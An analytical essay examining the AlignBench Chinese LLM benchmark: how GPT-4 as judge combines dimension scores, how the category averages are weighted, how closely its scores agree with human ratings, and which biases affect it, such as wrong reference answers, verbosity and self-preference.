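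A good reason to leave the decision to the judge is that a fixed weighted average cannot easily express the rule that a serious error caps the score at 2. Suppose an essay on the Tang dynasty gets 9 each for coherence, creativity and richness, but places the dynasty in the wrong millennium and so gets 2 for correctness and 4 for user satisfaction. Its plain average would be 6.6. Even if correctness and user satisfaction each counted three times as much as the other dimensions, the average would be 5, while the rules require 1 or 2.

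The disadvantage is that nobody knows how the judge combines the dimensions. In the integral example, GPT-4 gave an overall score of 3, which is the unweighted average of 2, 2, 6 and 2. If the first two dimensions had counted most, the overall score would have been closer to 2. One case doesn't prove that GPT-4 was averaging, but averaging explains this score better than the instructions do.

Every judgement ends with a full set of scores, so a larger test is possible. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure called schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a judge's overall scores that its scores on the separate criteria can explain. To calculate it, a researcher fits two regressions and takes the better fit. One treats the overall score as a weighted sum of the criterion scores, and the other also allows squares and products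 of those scores, so that a very low mark on one criterion can count for more than its usual weight. The paper quotes values from earlier work that range from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, which means the criterion scores leave nine-tenths of the variation unexplained for the first model and about a quarter for the second. Those values come from a different rubric, so they don't apply to GPT-4 on AlignBench, for which Liu and colleagues report no such figure. But they show that a judge can score every criterion and still base its overall score on something else.

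The dimension scores are not independent of one another either. The integral response lost marks for correctness, user satisfaction and completeness because of the same wrong formula. The user satisfaction score should be lower, since the user wanted the right answer. The lower completeness score is more doubtful, because the definition concerns missing information, and the response had plenty of information, although most of it was irrelevant. Psychologists call this a halo effect when human raters let their impression of one quality affect their ratings of others.

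*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to judge each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge has not just written about the others. AlignBench requests all of a response's scores at once. Separate requests would take four or five calls per response, or about 2,900 for each model tested instead of 683, before any call for the overall score. At 2023 GPT-4 prices, making one call per response was a reasonable way to save money. But because the scores are produced together, a model's low scores on three dimensions may reflect one weakness instead of three.

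### From 683 scores to one total

The last script averages the overall scores within each category. It then takes two further averages, one for reasoning and one for language, and the total is the mean of those two. With M and L for mathematics and logic, and F, C, O, W, R and P for fundamental language, Chinese understanding, open-ended questions, writing, role play and professional knowledge, the published figures fit this formula:

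Total = ½ × (M + L)/2 + ½ × (F + C + O + W + R + P)/6

The top model on the original leaderboard, gpt-4-1106-preview, scored 7.80 in mathematics and 7.66 in logic, which average to 7.73 for reasoning. Its scores in the six language categories were 7.99, 7.33, 8.61, 8.67, 8.47 and 8.65, which average to 8.29. Its published total of 8.01 is the mean of 7.73 and 8.29.

Each reasoning category therefore makes up a quarter of the total and each language category a twelfth, however many questions it has. Dividing a category's share by its number of questions gives the weight of each question. The last column of this table compares that weight with 1/683, the weight each question would have if all counted equally. These figures and the recalculated totals below are calculated from the published category sizes and averages.

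| Category | Questions | Share of total | Weight of one question (equal weighting = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 25.0% | 1.86 |
| Mathematics | 112 | 25.0% | 1.52 |
| Open-ended questions | 38 | 8.3% | 1.50 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 58 | 8.3% | 0.98 |
| Fundamental language ability | 68 | 8.3% | 0.84 |
| Writing ability | 75 | 8.3% | 0.76 |
| Task-oriented role play | 116 | 8.3% | 0.49 |
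| Professional knowledge | 124 | 8.3% | 0.46 |

One logic question counts about four times as much toward a model's total score as one professional-knowledge question. If the score for a model's response to a logic question rises from 2 to 8, the model's total rises by about 0.016. The same improvement on a law question, which tests professional knowledge, adds 0.004.

The weighting lowers the total of any model that is better with language than with reasoning, which in 2023 included every model on the leaderboard. The effect was largest for some of the Chinese assistants. Zhipu's best model, chatglm-turbo, averaged 7.49 on language and 5.00 on reasoning, for a total of 6.24. If every question counted equally, its total would be about 6.71. The total of gpt-4-0613, which was almost equally good at both, would rise only from 7.53 to about 7.60, so its lead over chatglm-turbo would shrink from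 1.29 points to about 0.89. The formula therefore did not favor ChatGLM, though the origin of the questions may have.

The top nine models would stay in the same order. Further down, Baichuan2-7B-Chat and InternLM-20B would overtake ChatGLM3-6B, but those three were already within 0.01 points of each other.

Liu and colleagues do not explain why reasoning should count for half. This weighting makes the total more sensitive to what they saw as the main weakness of Chinese models, which is useful for a laboratory trying to correct it. It fits less well with the aim of reflecting real use, since role play is popular with users but contributes only a twelfth of the total, the same as the 38 open-ended questions. Weighting all questions equally would not be neutral either, because each category's share would depend on how many of its questions the team happened to keep. A developer serving particular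 users does better to ignore the total and weight the category averages to suit those users.

### Why scores flatten out near 8

Because the reference answer is anchored at 8, a model that matches it on every question should get 7s and 8s, and so a total of 8 at most. To go higher, a model has to be clearly better than the reference answer. This limit mattered little in 2023, when most models fell well short of the reference answers.

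On many questions, a response can hardly improve on the reference answer. On the integral, a model can present the derivation more neatly or add a check for *n* = 1, but a strict judge would still give 8 to a response that is merely correct and well explained. The same applies to the question about the 600th bead and to most of the mathematics and logic questions, which make up half the total. Writing and advice leave more room, since a really good speech can be far better than a reference answer that is a corrected GPT-4 draft from 2023.

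The judge does not apply the ceiling of 8 strictly. gpt-4-1106-preview averaged above 8 in four of the six language categories, including 8.67 for writing. Its average of 7.80 for mathematics also suggests some leniency. If GPT-4 as judge had given exactly 8 to every correct solution and 2 to every wrong one, that average would mean that the model had solved about 108 of the 112 problems. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the model solved fewer and that the judge gave some of its correct solutions a 9 or a 10.

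When a model already scores high, real improvements barely change its total. If a model matches the reference answers and gets 8 on every question, and its writing then improves enough to get 9 on half of the writing questions, its writing average rises by 0.5 and its total by about 0.04. If it had instead been getting 2 on three logic puzzles and learned to solve them, its total would have risen slightly more. The ranking of strong models, including later ones with reported totals close to 8, therefore depends heavily on a few remaining reasoning failures and on how freely the judge gives 9s.

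Experiments by Li and colleagues give some support to the idea that treating the reference answer as worth 10 would have been better. They showed judges a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5. With labels of 1 to 4, several of the judges tended to give the response a score close to the label. With a label of 5, this tendency largely disappeared, and the scores correlated best with human ratings. AlignBench's label of 8 out of 10 is also below the maximum, so GPT-4 may give too many scores around 8 simply because the prompt mentions that number. But the result carries over only in part, because the references with lower labels in the experiment were deliberately written to be worse, matching the description of a 2 or a 3, whereas AlignBench gives an 8 to an answer that its annotators had tried to make as good as they could. A label of 10 would also have left no way to reward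 a response that was better than the reference answer.

Pointwise grading may contribute as much to the compression as the anchor of 8 does. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks on which language models score responses against a rubric, and finds that these scores separate similar models poorly. Among ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets. The paper attributes the limit to pointwise scoring with a rubric, not to the use of language models as judges. If that is right, raising the anchor or writing stronger reference answers would give AlignBench more room at the top of its scale, but strong models would still be hard to tell apart unless the judge compared their responses directly.

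## How closely the scores match human ratings

To measure how closely GPT-4's scores match people's judgments, Liu and colleagues drew 400 questions at random from AlignBench, oversampling the smaller categories, and collected responses from eight models: GPT-4, three versions of ChatGLM, SparkDesk, Qwen-plus-v1-search, InternLM-7B-Chat and Chinese-Llama2-7B-Chat. Annotators saw each question and its reference answer and rated all 3,200 responses from 1 to 5, where 1 meant irrelevant, incorrect or potentially harmful.

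GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) then scored the same responses from 1 to 10 with three prompts. The general prompt was adapted from MT-Bench and produced the score of 7 for the wrong integral. The rules-only prompt adds the five score bands and the fixed score of 8 for the reference answer. The full prompt, which AlignBench uses, also has the separate dimensions. All three include the reference answer, so the study does not measure the benefit of having a reference.

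### Three measures of agreement

Two of the three measures use the Pearson correlation, *r*, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if one set falls exactly as the other rises. It ignores the units, so it can compare ratings out of 5 with scores out of 10. If *h* is a human rating, *g* is GPT-4's score for the same response, and a bar marks an average, then:

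*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*g* − *ḡ*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*g* − *ḡ*)²]

The measures differ in what they compare. In this invented example, four models answer two questions:

| Model | Question 1, human | Question 1, GPT-4 | Question 2, human | Question 2, GPT-4 | Average, human | Average, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 |
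| D | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

- **Sample-level correlation** takes one question at a time, correlates the two sets of scores for its responses, and averages the results over all questions. Here *r* is 0.87 for each question, so the average is 0.87.
- **System-level correlation** first averages each model's scores over all questions and then correlates the averages. Here it is 0.97, because some errors cancel out. GPT-4 put A above B on the first question and well below B on the second.
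- **Agreement rate** is the share of pairs of responses that GPT-4 and the human raters put in the same order. Each question here has six pairs. The raters gave A and B the same rating on the second question, so that pair drops out and 11 remain. GPT-4 agrees on eight of them, reverses two, and gives B and C the same score on the second question although the raters preferred C. The rate is 73% if that last pair counts as a disagreement and 80% if it drops out too.

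Liu and colleagues exclude pairs of responses that the annotators rated as ties, because they think these responses often differ slightly in ways that GPT-4 detects and the annotators overlook. That may be true of some pairs, but in others GPT-4 may have given different scores to equally good responses. Either way, the remaining pairs have clearer differences and are easier to judge correctly. The paper does not make clear how it treats pairs that only GPT-4 scored as ties.

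At the sample level, *r* is undefined for any question whose eight responses all get the same human rating, because the formula divides by zero. This might happen on a logic puzzle that every model gets wrong. The paper does not explain how the team handled such questions.

### Small gains over a simpler prompt

| Prompt | Sample-level correlation | System-level correlation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
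| General | 0.618 | 0.998 | 0.751 |
| Rules-only | 0.628 | 0.999 | 0.724 |
| Full | 0.638 | 0.998 | 0.753 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their full prompt performs best, particularly on the first and third measures. The ordering is right, but the gains are small. The bands and the dimensions each added 0.010 to the sample-level correlation, and the agreement rate rose by only 0.002 over the general prompt. Each question has eight responses, which make 28 pairs, or 11,200 across all questions. Eight whole-number ratings on a five-point scale must include at least three ties, which leaves at most 10,000 untied pairs. The gain in agreement is therefore about 20 pairs.

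With the bands alone, the agreement rate fell by 0.027, or up to 270 pairs. This may be because the bands discourage 9s and 10s, which narrows the range of scores and produces more ties. If GPT-4's ties counted as disagreements, the rate would fall even if GPT-4 reversed no more pairs than before. The paper does not include the number of ties under each prompt, which would settle this.

It also has no confidence intervals. If the correlations for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible with only eight responses to a question, the average over 400 questions has a margin of error of about ±0.03. The differences between prompts are more certain because all three were used to score the same responses, but they could still be partly due to chance. A developer who used the general prompt instead would probably get much the same ranking of models.

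GPT-4 agreed with people less often on AlignBench than in the MT-Bench study, where it matched human votes 85% of the time, excluding ties. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judges Chinese less well than English, because the studies also differed in method. In the MT-Bench study GPT-4 compared two responses directly, while the AlignBench team derived each preference from two separate scores and had filtered the questions for difficulty. Liu and colleagues call the agreement excellent in their analysis, but their list of limitations says the correlation has plenty of room for improvement.

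### Chinese understanding and writing

The category results vary more than the overall figures. Each cell lists the values for the general, rules-only and full prompts, in that order.

| Category | Sample-level correlation | System-level correlation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 0.738 / 0.709 / 0.739 | 0.983 / 0.981 / 0.991 | 0.827 / 0.775 / 0.803 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 0.576 / 0.667 / 0.634 | 0.829 / 0.901 / 0.869 | 0.784 / 0.764 / 0.817 |
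| Fundamental language ability | 0.549 / 0.568 / 0.589 | 0.992 / 0.987 / 0.995 | 0.692 / 0.686 / 0.701 |
| Mathematics | 0.669 / 0.689 / 0.677 | 0.990 / 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.780 / 0.745 / 0.773 |
| Writing ability | 0.548 / 0.524 / 0.544 | 0.978 / 0.976 / 0.960 | 0.714 / 0.651 / 0.697 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.524 / 0.541 / 0.539 | 0.938 / 0.979 / 0.936 | 0.665 / 0.667 / 0.679 |
| Task-oriented role play | 0.621 / 0.673 / 0.653 | 0.979 / 0.981 / 0.987 | 0.735 / 0.750 / 0.759 |
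| Logical reasoning | 0.600 / 0.581 / 0.622 | 0.980 / 0.975 / 0.978 | 0.784 / 0.743 / 0.791 |

Chinese understanding has the lowest system-level correlation under every prompt, but with the full prompt it has the highest agreement rate of any category. This could happen if GPT-4 consistently overrates or underrates particular models in this category. Averaging a model's scores over many questions removes most random error, but not consistent bias. The paper does not identify any model that GPT-4 misjudges in this way, and chance may also contribute because the category has at most 58 questions.

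The bands helped most in this category, raising the sample-level correlation by 0.091. A likely reason is that GPT-4 is less reliable on Chinese characters and culture than on physics, so it benefits more from strict instructions to compare a response with a reference that a Chinese annotator has checked. Adding the dimensions then removed about a third of that gain.

ERNIE Bot led the newer GPT-4 by 0.27 points in Chinese understanding on the leaderboard, but the low system-level correlation makes this only weak evidence that Baidu's assistant was better than OpenAI's in this category. Seven models or model families from the human study also appear on the leaderboard, where their averages for Chinese understanding have a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. If the eight models in the study varied about as much, a correlation of 0.869 means that the averages GPT-4 gave as judge typically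 differ by around 0.6 points from those predicted by a straight-line fit to the human averages.

On writing tasks, the full prompt did worse than the general prompt on all three measures, and the bands alone did even worse on two. The bands define a 7 or 8 as close in quality to the reference answer, but a good poem may have little in common with the reference poem. The annotators saw the same reference but may have felt freer to depart from it. This explanation fits the role-play results less well, since the bands raised both the sample-level correlation and the agreement rate there.

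The agreement rate for professional knowledge and mathematics was also lower with the full prompt than with the general one. Together with writing, these categories contain 311 of the 683 questions. Open-ended questions had the lowest sample-level correlation and agreement rate with the full prompt, at 0.539 and 0.679. With ties excluded, random guessing would give an agreement rate of 0.5. The benchmark has only 38 open-ended questions, so even if the study included all of them, the sample-level correlation would have a margin of error of nearly ±0.1 under the same assumption as before.

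### Why a correlation of 0.998 is easy to reach

The overall system-level correlations, which Liu and colleagues regard as evidence that GPT-4 is a reliable judge, are largely determined by the strongest and weakest of the eight models. On the leaderboard, GPT-4 scored above 7.5, while InternLM-Chat-7B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored below 3.7. Almost any sensible judge would put GPT-4 at the top and those two at the bottom.

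Suppose people give eight models average scores of 3.6, 3.7, 4.5, 5.7, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2 and 7.5. A judge gives the same averages to the top model and the bottom three but reverses the middle four, so the models people scored 5.7, 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2 get 6.2, 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7. The correlation is still 0.977 over all eight models, but it is −0.97 among the middle four. If the judge instead swaps only the models at 5.7 and 5.8, the overall correlation is 0.999, higher than the full prompt's 0.998.

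The result does rule out large errors in the overall scores of these eight models. With a spread like the one in the example, a correlation of 0.998 means the judge's averages typically lie within about 0.1 points of the line that best fits them to the human averages. That is accurate enough to separate GPT-4 from ChatGLM but too coarse for much of the leaderboard, where ERNIE Bot beat GPT-3.5-turbo by 0.06 points and three smaller models were within 0.01 of one another.

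Agreement with human ratings can be much lower when there are fewer questions and weaker answers. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o and two people marked models' answers to open-ended questions from Japan's national school assessment. Across all the models, the accuracy figures from GPT-4o's marks and from the human marks correlated at 0.899 for ten science questions, 0.600 for ten maths questions, and about zero for four questions on the Japanese language. Without the open-weight models, the correlation for Japanese was −0.598. The paper attributes this partly to the small number of questions and partly to a narrow range of results, since people marked only about a quarter of the answers as right. AlignBench averages over far more questions, so its correlation would not fall this far. But a developer choosing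 between two strong assistants faces a similarly narrow range, and the study did not test GPT-4 on that task.

The category correlations are also imprecise because they are calculated from only eight models. If these are treated as a random sample of all models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.98 for the Chinese understanding correlation of 0.869. The three prompts' correlations in that category (0.829, 0.901 and 0.869) are all well inside this interval.

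### What the raters had in common with the judge

The annotators and GPT-4 used the same reference answers, so a wrong reference, such as the one that named Japan as a neighbour of China, could mislead both. Their shared mistake would then count as agreement. The annotators may well have caught an error this obvious, but they would have missed more errors in questions about organic chemistry.

The shared reference also limits what the results show. They measure how well GPT-4 agrees with people who grade against a reference, which is a reasonable test of a marking scheme. But people who ask an assistant for advice have no reference answer to compare with its reply, and they may prefer a short reply to the thorough one that GPT-4 drafted and an annotator corrected. The results are therefore weaker evidence about users' preferences, which are part of AlignBench's definition of alignment.

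Liu and colleagues do not report how many annotators rated each response or how well annotators agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4's sample-level correlation of 0.638 is good. Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate with one annotator's ratings only at about the square root of the typical correlation between two annotators. If two annotators typically correlated at 0.45, the limit would be 0.67, and GPT-4 would be close to it. If they correlated at 0.9, the limit would be 0.95, and GPT-4 would be well below it.

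*MEDAL* (2025), a study of multilingual chatbot conversations, suggests that Chinese raters can't be assumed to agree closely. Two annotators' overall scores for Chinese dialogues were within one point of each other 68% of the time, compared with 84% for English, 82% for Portuguese and 76% for French. Different people rated each language, so the gap may come from the annotators or the dialogues. Raters who can see a reference answer would probably agree more often.

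By contrast, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, reports both missing figures. The average of three judge models correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.78 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.82), while pairs of human raters correlated at about 0.71. This comparison somewhat favors the judges, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Still, it helps readers interpret the 0.78, and AlignBench reports no such comparison for its 0.638.

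### Fewer 9s and 10s

Liu and colleagues also defend the score bands on the grounds that GPT-4 gives fewer top marks with them. They plot the cumulative distributions of the human ratings and of GPT-4's scores with and without the bands. Each curve shows the share of responses that scored at or below each point on the scale. If a curve reaches 70% at a score of 8, the other 30% of responses got a 9 or a 10. GPT-4's curve is closer to the human curve with the bands than with the general prompt, which lacks them.

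The conversion between scales makes the comparison less exact than it looks. The annotators rated responses on a five-point scale, but the plot has a single axis that runs to 10, and the paper does not explain how the team placed the human ratings on it. If the team doubled the ratings, a 5 became a 10 and no human rating could be a 9.

A matching distribution also doesn't show that the right responses got the high scores. A judge could shuffle the human ratings among the responses at random and match the human distribution perfectly, with a correlation near zero. The rules-only prompt brought the distribution closer to the human one but lowered the agreement rate. With the bands, GPT-4 gives top marks about as rarely as people do, which helps anyone who wants to read a score of 8 as "about as good as the reference" but is of little use to a developer who only wants to know which of two models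 is better.

### Which explanations people preferred

A developer who wants to fix a model's weaknesses needs GPT-4's comments as well as its scores. In a separate study, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 explain its judgement of 500 responses, using each of the three prompts. They then paired the explanations for each response, giving 1,500 comparisons in total. Human evaluators chose the better explanation in each pair or called a tie. They considered whether the explanation was reasonable, correct and fair; whether it was logical, well organised, comprehensive and detailed; and whether it matched the score.

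| Comparison | First wins | Ties | Second wins | Total | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vs general | 217 | 94 | 155 | 466 | 58.3% |
| Full vs rules-only | 241 | 102 | 139 | 482 | 63.4% |
| Rules-only vs general | 186 | 167 | 147 | 500 | 55.9% |

The counts in the ACL version add up to 1,448, which leaves 52 comparisons unaccounted for. The paper also prints a margin of victory for each row, and these margins are correct only if every row has 500 comparisons. For the first row, it gives 12.4 percentage points, while the printed counts give 13.3. The missing comparisons may be ties, typing errors or unusable explanations. The main result would hold even if the full prompt had lost all of them, because its win rates would still be 53.4% and 60.6%.

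The order of the results is odder, because the full prompt should have had its largest win over the general prompt. Its explanations beat the rules-only ones, which in turn beat the general ones. If evaluators had judged every pair on a single scale of quality, the other two results would predict a win rate of about 69% for the full prompt over the general one, but the actual rate was 58.3%. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in sixty. Perhaps evaluators valued different qualities in different pairs, such as the match with the score in one and the amount of detail in another. Liu and colleagues do not comment on the pattern.

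The criteria also gave the full prompt an advantage. Evaluators were told to reward detail, and the full prompt has GPT-4 comment on four or five dimensions, while the other two call for a short explanation. The dimension headings would also have made the full prompt's explanations easy to recognise. Its wins are good evidence that people find the longer, structured comments more useful to read. They are weaker evidence that those comments identify the actual mistakes in a response more often, because correctness was only one part of one criterion. For example, the comments on the integral were detailed and well organised but described contradictory reasoning as coherent.

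### Later tests with Chinese-language responses

More recent studies have compared judge models with human raters on Chinese material, using other questions, prompts and judges. Agreement depends heavily on the task and tends to be highest on narrow tasks.

*Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026) tested models on translating a playful form of Chinese internet slang. On 150 items, the judge and expert annotators typically reached a weighted kappa of 0.8 to 0.9. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In this task, the judge and the experts could check whether each translation preserved the original meaning.

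*Fùxì* (2025), a benchmark for ancient Chinese, had three experts agree on a verdict for each of 1,000 GPT-4o responses. The judge matched their verdicts 89.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.764. Kappa was only 0.567 on a type of folk saying whose second half explains the first, and human annotators also agreed less on such subjective tasks. The judge wrongly marked down poetry responses that validly offered three possible verse forms, and leaving out the poetry task raised kappa to 0.830. The paper presents this as support for the judge on most tasks, but the poetry errors matter more to a developer who needs poetry scored. Every response came from one model, so the study cannot show whether the judge ranks different models correctly.

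Results were less favourable for medical answers. In *HealMed* (2026), medical experts and a judge model scored the same responses on five criteria, each from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the five scores. For Chinese, 88.9% of the judge's averages were within one point of the experts', but the concordance coefficient was only 0.56. Being within one point is easy on a five-point scale, particularly if most responses get similar ratings. The concordance coefficient, in its usual form, is like a correlation that also falls when one side scores consistently higher or lower. For example, if a judge added one point to every expert rating and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the Pearson correlation would be 1 but the concordance would be 0.67.

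On Chinese responses, the judge and the experts differed most in scoring how well a response matched the reference answer. AlignBench depends on that comparison, so the result is a reason to doubt that a reference makes a judge's scores interchangeable with an expert's. *HealMed* found that 95.6% of the judge's scores for Thai were within one point of the experts', with a concordance of 0.77, but the figures for Japanese were only 64.4% and 0.11. A judge validated in one language therefore needs to be checked again before it is used in another.

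*TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese voice assistants, wrote its instructions for human raters separately from the judge's prompt, so similar wording could not account for their agreement. This avoided a weakness of the AlignBench study, where the human raters' description of a score of 1 closely resembles the judge's lowest score band. Three people rated responses from five voice models in random order without seeing the judges' scores. On 500 responses to speakers of Chinese dialects, both judge models' scores had correlations above 0.73 with the human ratings. The raters agreed with each other much more about dialect than about whether a reply suited the speaker's emotions. AlignBench's emotional role-play questions raise the same difficulty, and its average for role-play doesn't show how well GPT-4 agreed with people on those questions.

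Agreement with human ratings can depend as much on the judge as on the task. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three legal experts rate, from 1 to 10, the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 Chinese cases. The judge that agreed most closely with the experts was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, whose correlations with them were close to those among the experts themselves. GPT-4o agreed less well, which the paper tentatively attributes to its having seen fewer Chinese legal texts in training. On AlignBench's law questions, a laboratory might therefore get scores closer to human ratings from a Chinese model than from GPT-4. It could check this by having the Chinese model score responses that people have already rated, as the CritiqueLLM team did when it tested several judges on 250 AlignBench questions.

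## Where the judge goes wrong

Errors that consistently favour one kind of response do the most harm to a ranking, because averaging over 683 questions does not remove them. Liu and colleagues give two cases in which GPT-4 misjudged a response because of a faulty reference answer. They also list position, verbosity and self-preference bias as problems for future research.

### Wrong reference answers

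The first case is the question about which of China's neighbours has the highest GDP, for which the reference answer wrongly gives Japan. The response correctly gave India, but GPT-4 called this an obvious factual error and wrote that the correctness score should be low, although GPT-4 could answer the question correctly itself.

The prompt made this mistake likely. It describes the reference as high-quality and tells the judge to begin by listing where the response falls short of it. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the reference could be wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, that training a model to be a helpful assistant may weaken its ability to correct a user's errors. Both explanations are plausible, and one case is not enough to choose between them.

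Other judges make the opposite mistake. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often kept grading by their own knowledge. They graded almost as accurately as with the original reference when the replacement matched what they already believed, so they could follow the procedure but tended to abandon it when the reference contradicted their beliefs. Such a judge would probably have accepted India. It might also overrule a correct reference on a Chinese idiom it had misunderstood, which is where an annotator's knowledge is most valuable.

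AlignBench corrects its reference answers through human review, web evidence and the changes in version 1.1, which fixes the errors that someone finds. A developer could find more by having the judge answer all 683 questions without a reference, then checking by hand every item where its answer differs from the reference. With GPT-4 as the judge, this check would have exposed the faulty reference answer "Japan".

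A person should make the final decision, because the judge's own answer can also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that answer a question themselves before grading a response. This made them much better at spotting wrong responses when their own answer was right, but worse at grading when it was wrong, because they used it as a reference.

A wrong reference can change a ranking when models disagree. If the reference gives Japan when the correct answer is India, a model that answers Japan beats one that answers India. If every model answers India, they all lose the same points and the ranking stays the same. Hard questions produce more of this disagreement than easy ones, and AlignBench selected hard questions.

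### False details that the reference does not cover

The second case is the Olympics question, where the reference was only the year and GPT-4 gave a 9 to a response that added false details. The response claimed more than thirty countries took part in the first modern Games, while Liu and colleagues put the number at 13. A reply of "1896" alone would have matched the reference and earned about an 8, so adding a false detail raised the score by about a point.

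GPT-4 could in principle have checked the number against its own knowledge, but language-model judges are often bad at this. *Do Before You Judge* describes them as better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones. A response full of plausible details can therefore score too high, because each detail looks like a reason to raise the score even if it is wrong.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a similar preference for more informative answers in judges that compare two answers about an image. The judges were more than 65% accurate on the original pairs, and the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of those pairs. When the researchers removed pairs until it was wrong in half of them, accuracy fell to slightly better than guessing. The judges did well on the original data largely because the more informative answer was usually the better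 one.

AlignBench has no images, but the same problem could affect its human study. The study's eight models ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and the stronger ones probably gave more details and got more of them right. A judge that scored answers only on their detail would therefore have agreed with the annotators fairly often. It would be much less reliable for choosing between two fluent assistants when one makes up more details than the other.

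Liu and colleagues propose a separate fact-checking tool with an up-to-date database, but AlignBench does not include one. Longer references would help with claims that annotators expect, such as the number of countries at the first Games, but they cannot cover everything a response might make up. The correctness dimension does not solve the problem, because the judge will not mark down a false claim it fails to detect.

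### Longer responses

Liu and colleagues claim that scoring each dimension separately reduces verbosity bias, and support this with one example, the incorrectly solved integral whose score fell from 7 to 3. Testing the claim properly would have required lengthening many responses without improving them and measuring how much the scores rose under each prompt.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a test of whether judges prefer longer responses. It used 50 pairs, each with a response and a longer version that elaborated without adding facts. A score of 0 meant no preference, and a positive score meant a preference for the longer version. The judges that the paper calls Pro, Llama and Flash scored +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24, while Claude scored −0.12. All four could usually tell a complete response from a truncated one, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00, so the three that preferred longer versions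 were responding to quality as well as length.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed piece of harmless padding to responses in LLMBar, an English set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and roughly 0.13 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. The bias varied greatly between judges, so a new judge could change the advantage that a long-winded assistant gets. Neither experiment included AlignBench's judge, gpt-4-0613, so they do not establish how biased it was.

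Some benchmarks correct for length after the judge has finished. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes how researchers corrected win rates by using a regression to estimate length's effect on the judge's preferences, then removing that effect. The corrected results matched rankings from human votes more closely. The same review describes work that attributes the success of longer responses mainly to the extra information in them. If that is right, correcting for length may also remove credit that some responses deserve.

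AlignBench does not correct for length, and some of its dimensions, such as richness and completeness, tend to reward it. The dimensions may well reduce verbosity bias in mathematics, where a long wrong answer fails on correctness, but increase it in writing and role play. A developer could test this by lengthening 100 responses without adding content and having the judge score both versions with the general and full prompts, which would take 400 judgements.

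### Responses that resemble GPT-4's

GPT-4 both drafted AlignBench's reference answers and graded the responses, so self-preference bias could enter the benchmark in two ways. One explanation is that a language model assigns a high probability to text in its own style and tends to rate familiar text more highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that connect the bias to familiarity or probability, and others in which judges favour models from their own family or models that behave like them.

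The reference answers may add to this effect, because the scoring bands give higher scores to answers closer to what GPT-4 drafted. Any model fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses would also benefit. It could score higher on AlignBench partly because it had picked up GPT-4's style, even if users did not find it more helpful.

GPT-4 was probably the best of the 17 models, so its high scores alone are not evidence of bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by taking the score a judge gives its own response and subtracting a trusted "gold" judgement of that response. If GPT-4 gives itself an 8 and the gold judgement is also 8, the difference is zero, even if other models score much lower.

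*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that gets a hard question wrong may accept its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong, and would accept another model's wrong answer just as readily. The paper therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior response than a similarly inferior one from a model of about the same ability. This matters for AlignBench because the filter kept difficult questions, on which GPT-4 would have made more such errors.

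The AlignBench team had data for the first method, since people rated responses from GPT-4 and seven other models. Their paper does not compare the two sets of scores model by model, and there could be a moderate bias despite the system-level correlation of 0.998. In the earlier example of eight models with human averages from 3.6 to 7.5, the correlation would still be 0.998 if a judge matched those averages exactly except for adding 0.3 points to the top model. A bias of that size could not explain gpt-4-0613's lead of 1.29 points over the best ChatGLM model, but it could easily decide the ranking of two assistants of similar quality if one of them wrote more like GPT-4.

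Recent experiments suggest that how much a judge favors its own answers depends on the task. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested models on cybersecurity questions, with GPT-5.4 as both the judge and one of the models tested. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded 48,612 stored responses from each of nine models. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 ranked first under both, and its score was only 0.22 percentage points higher when it judged itself than when Claude judged it.

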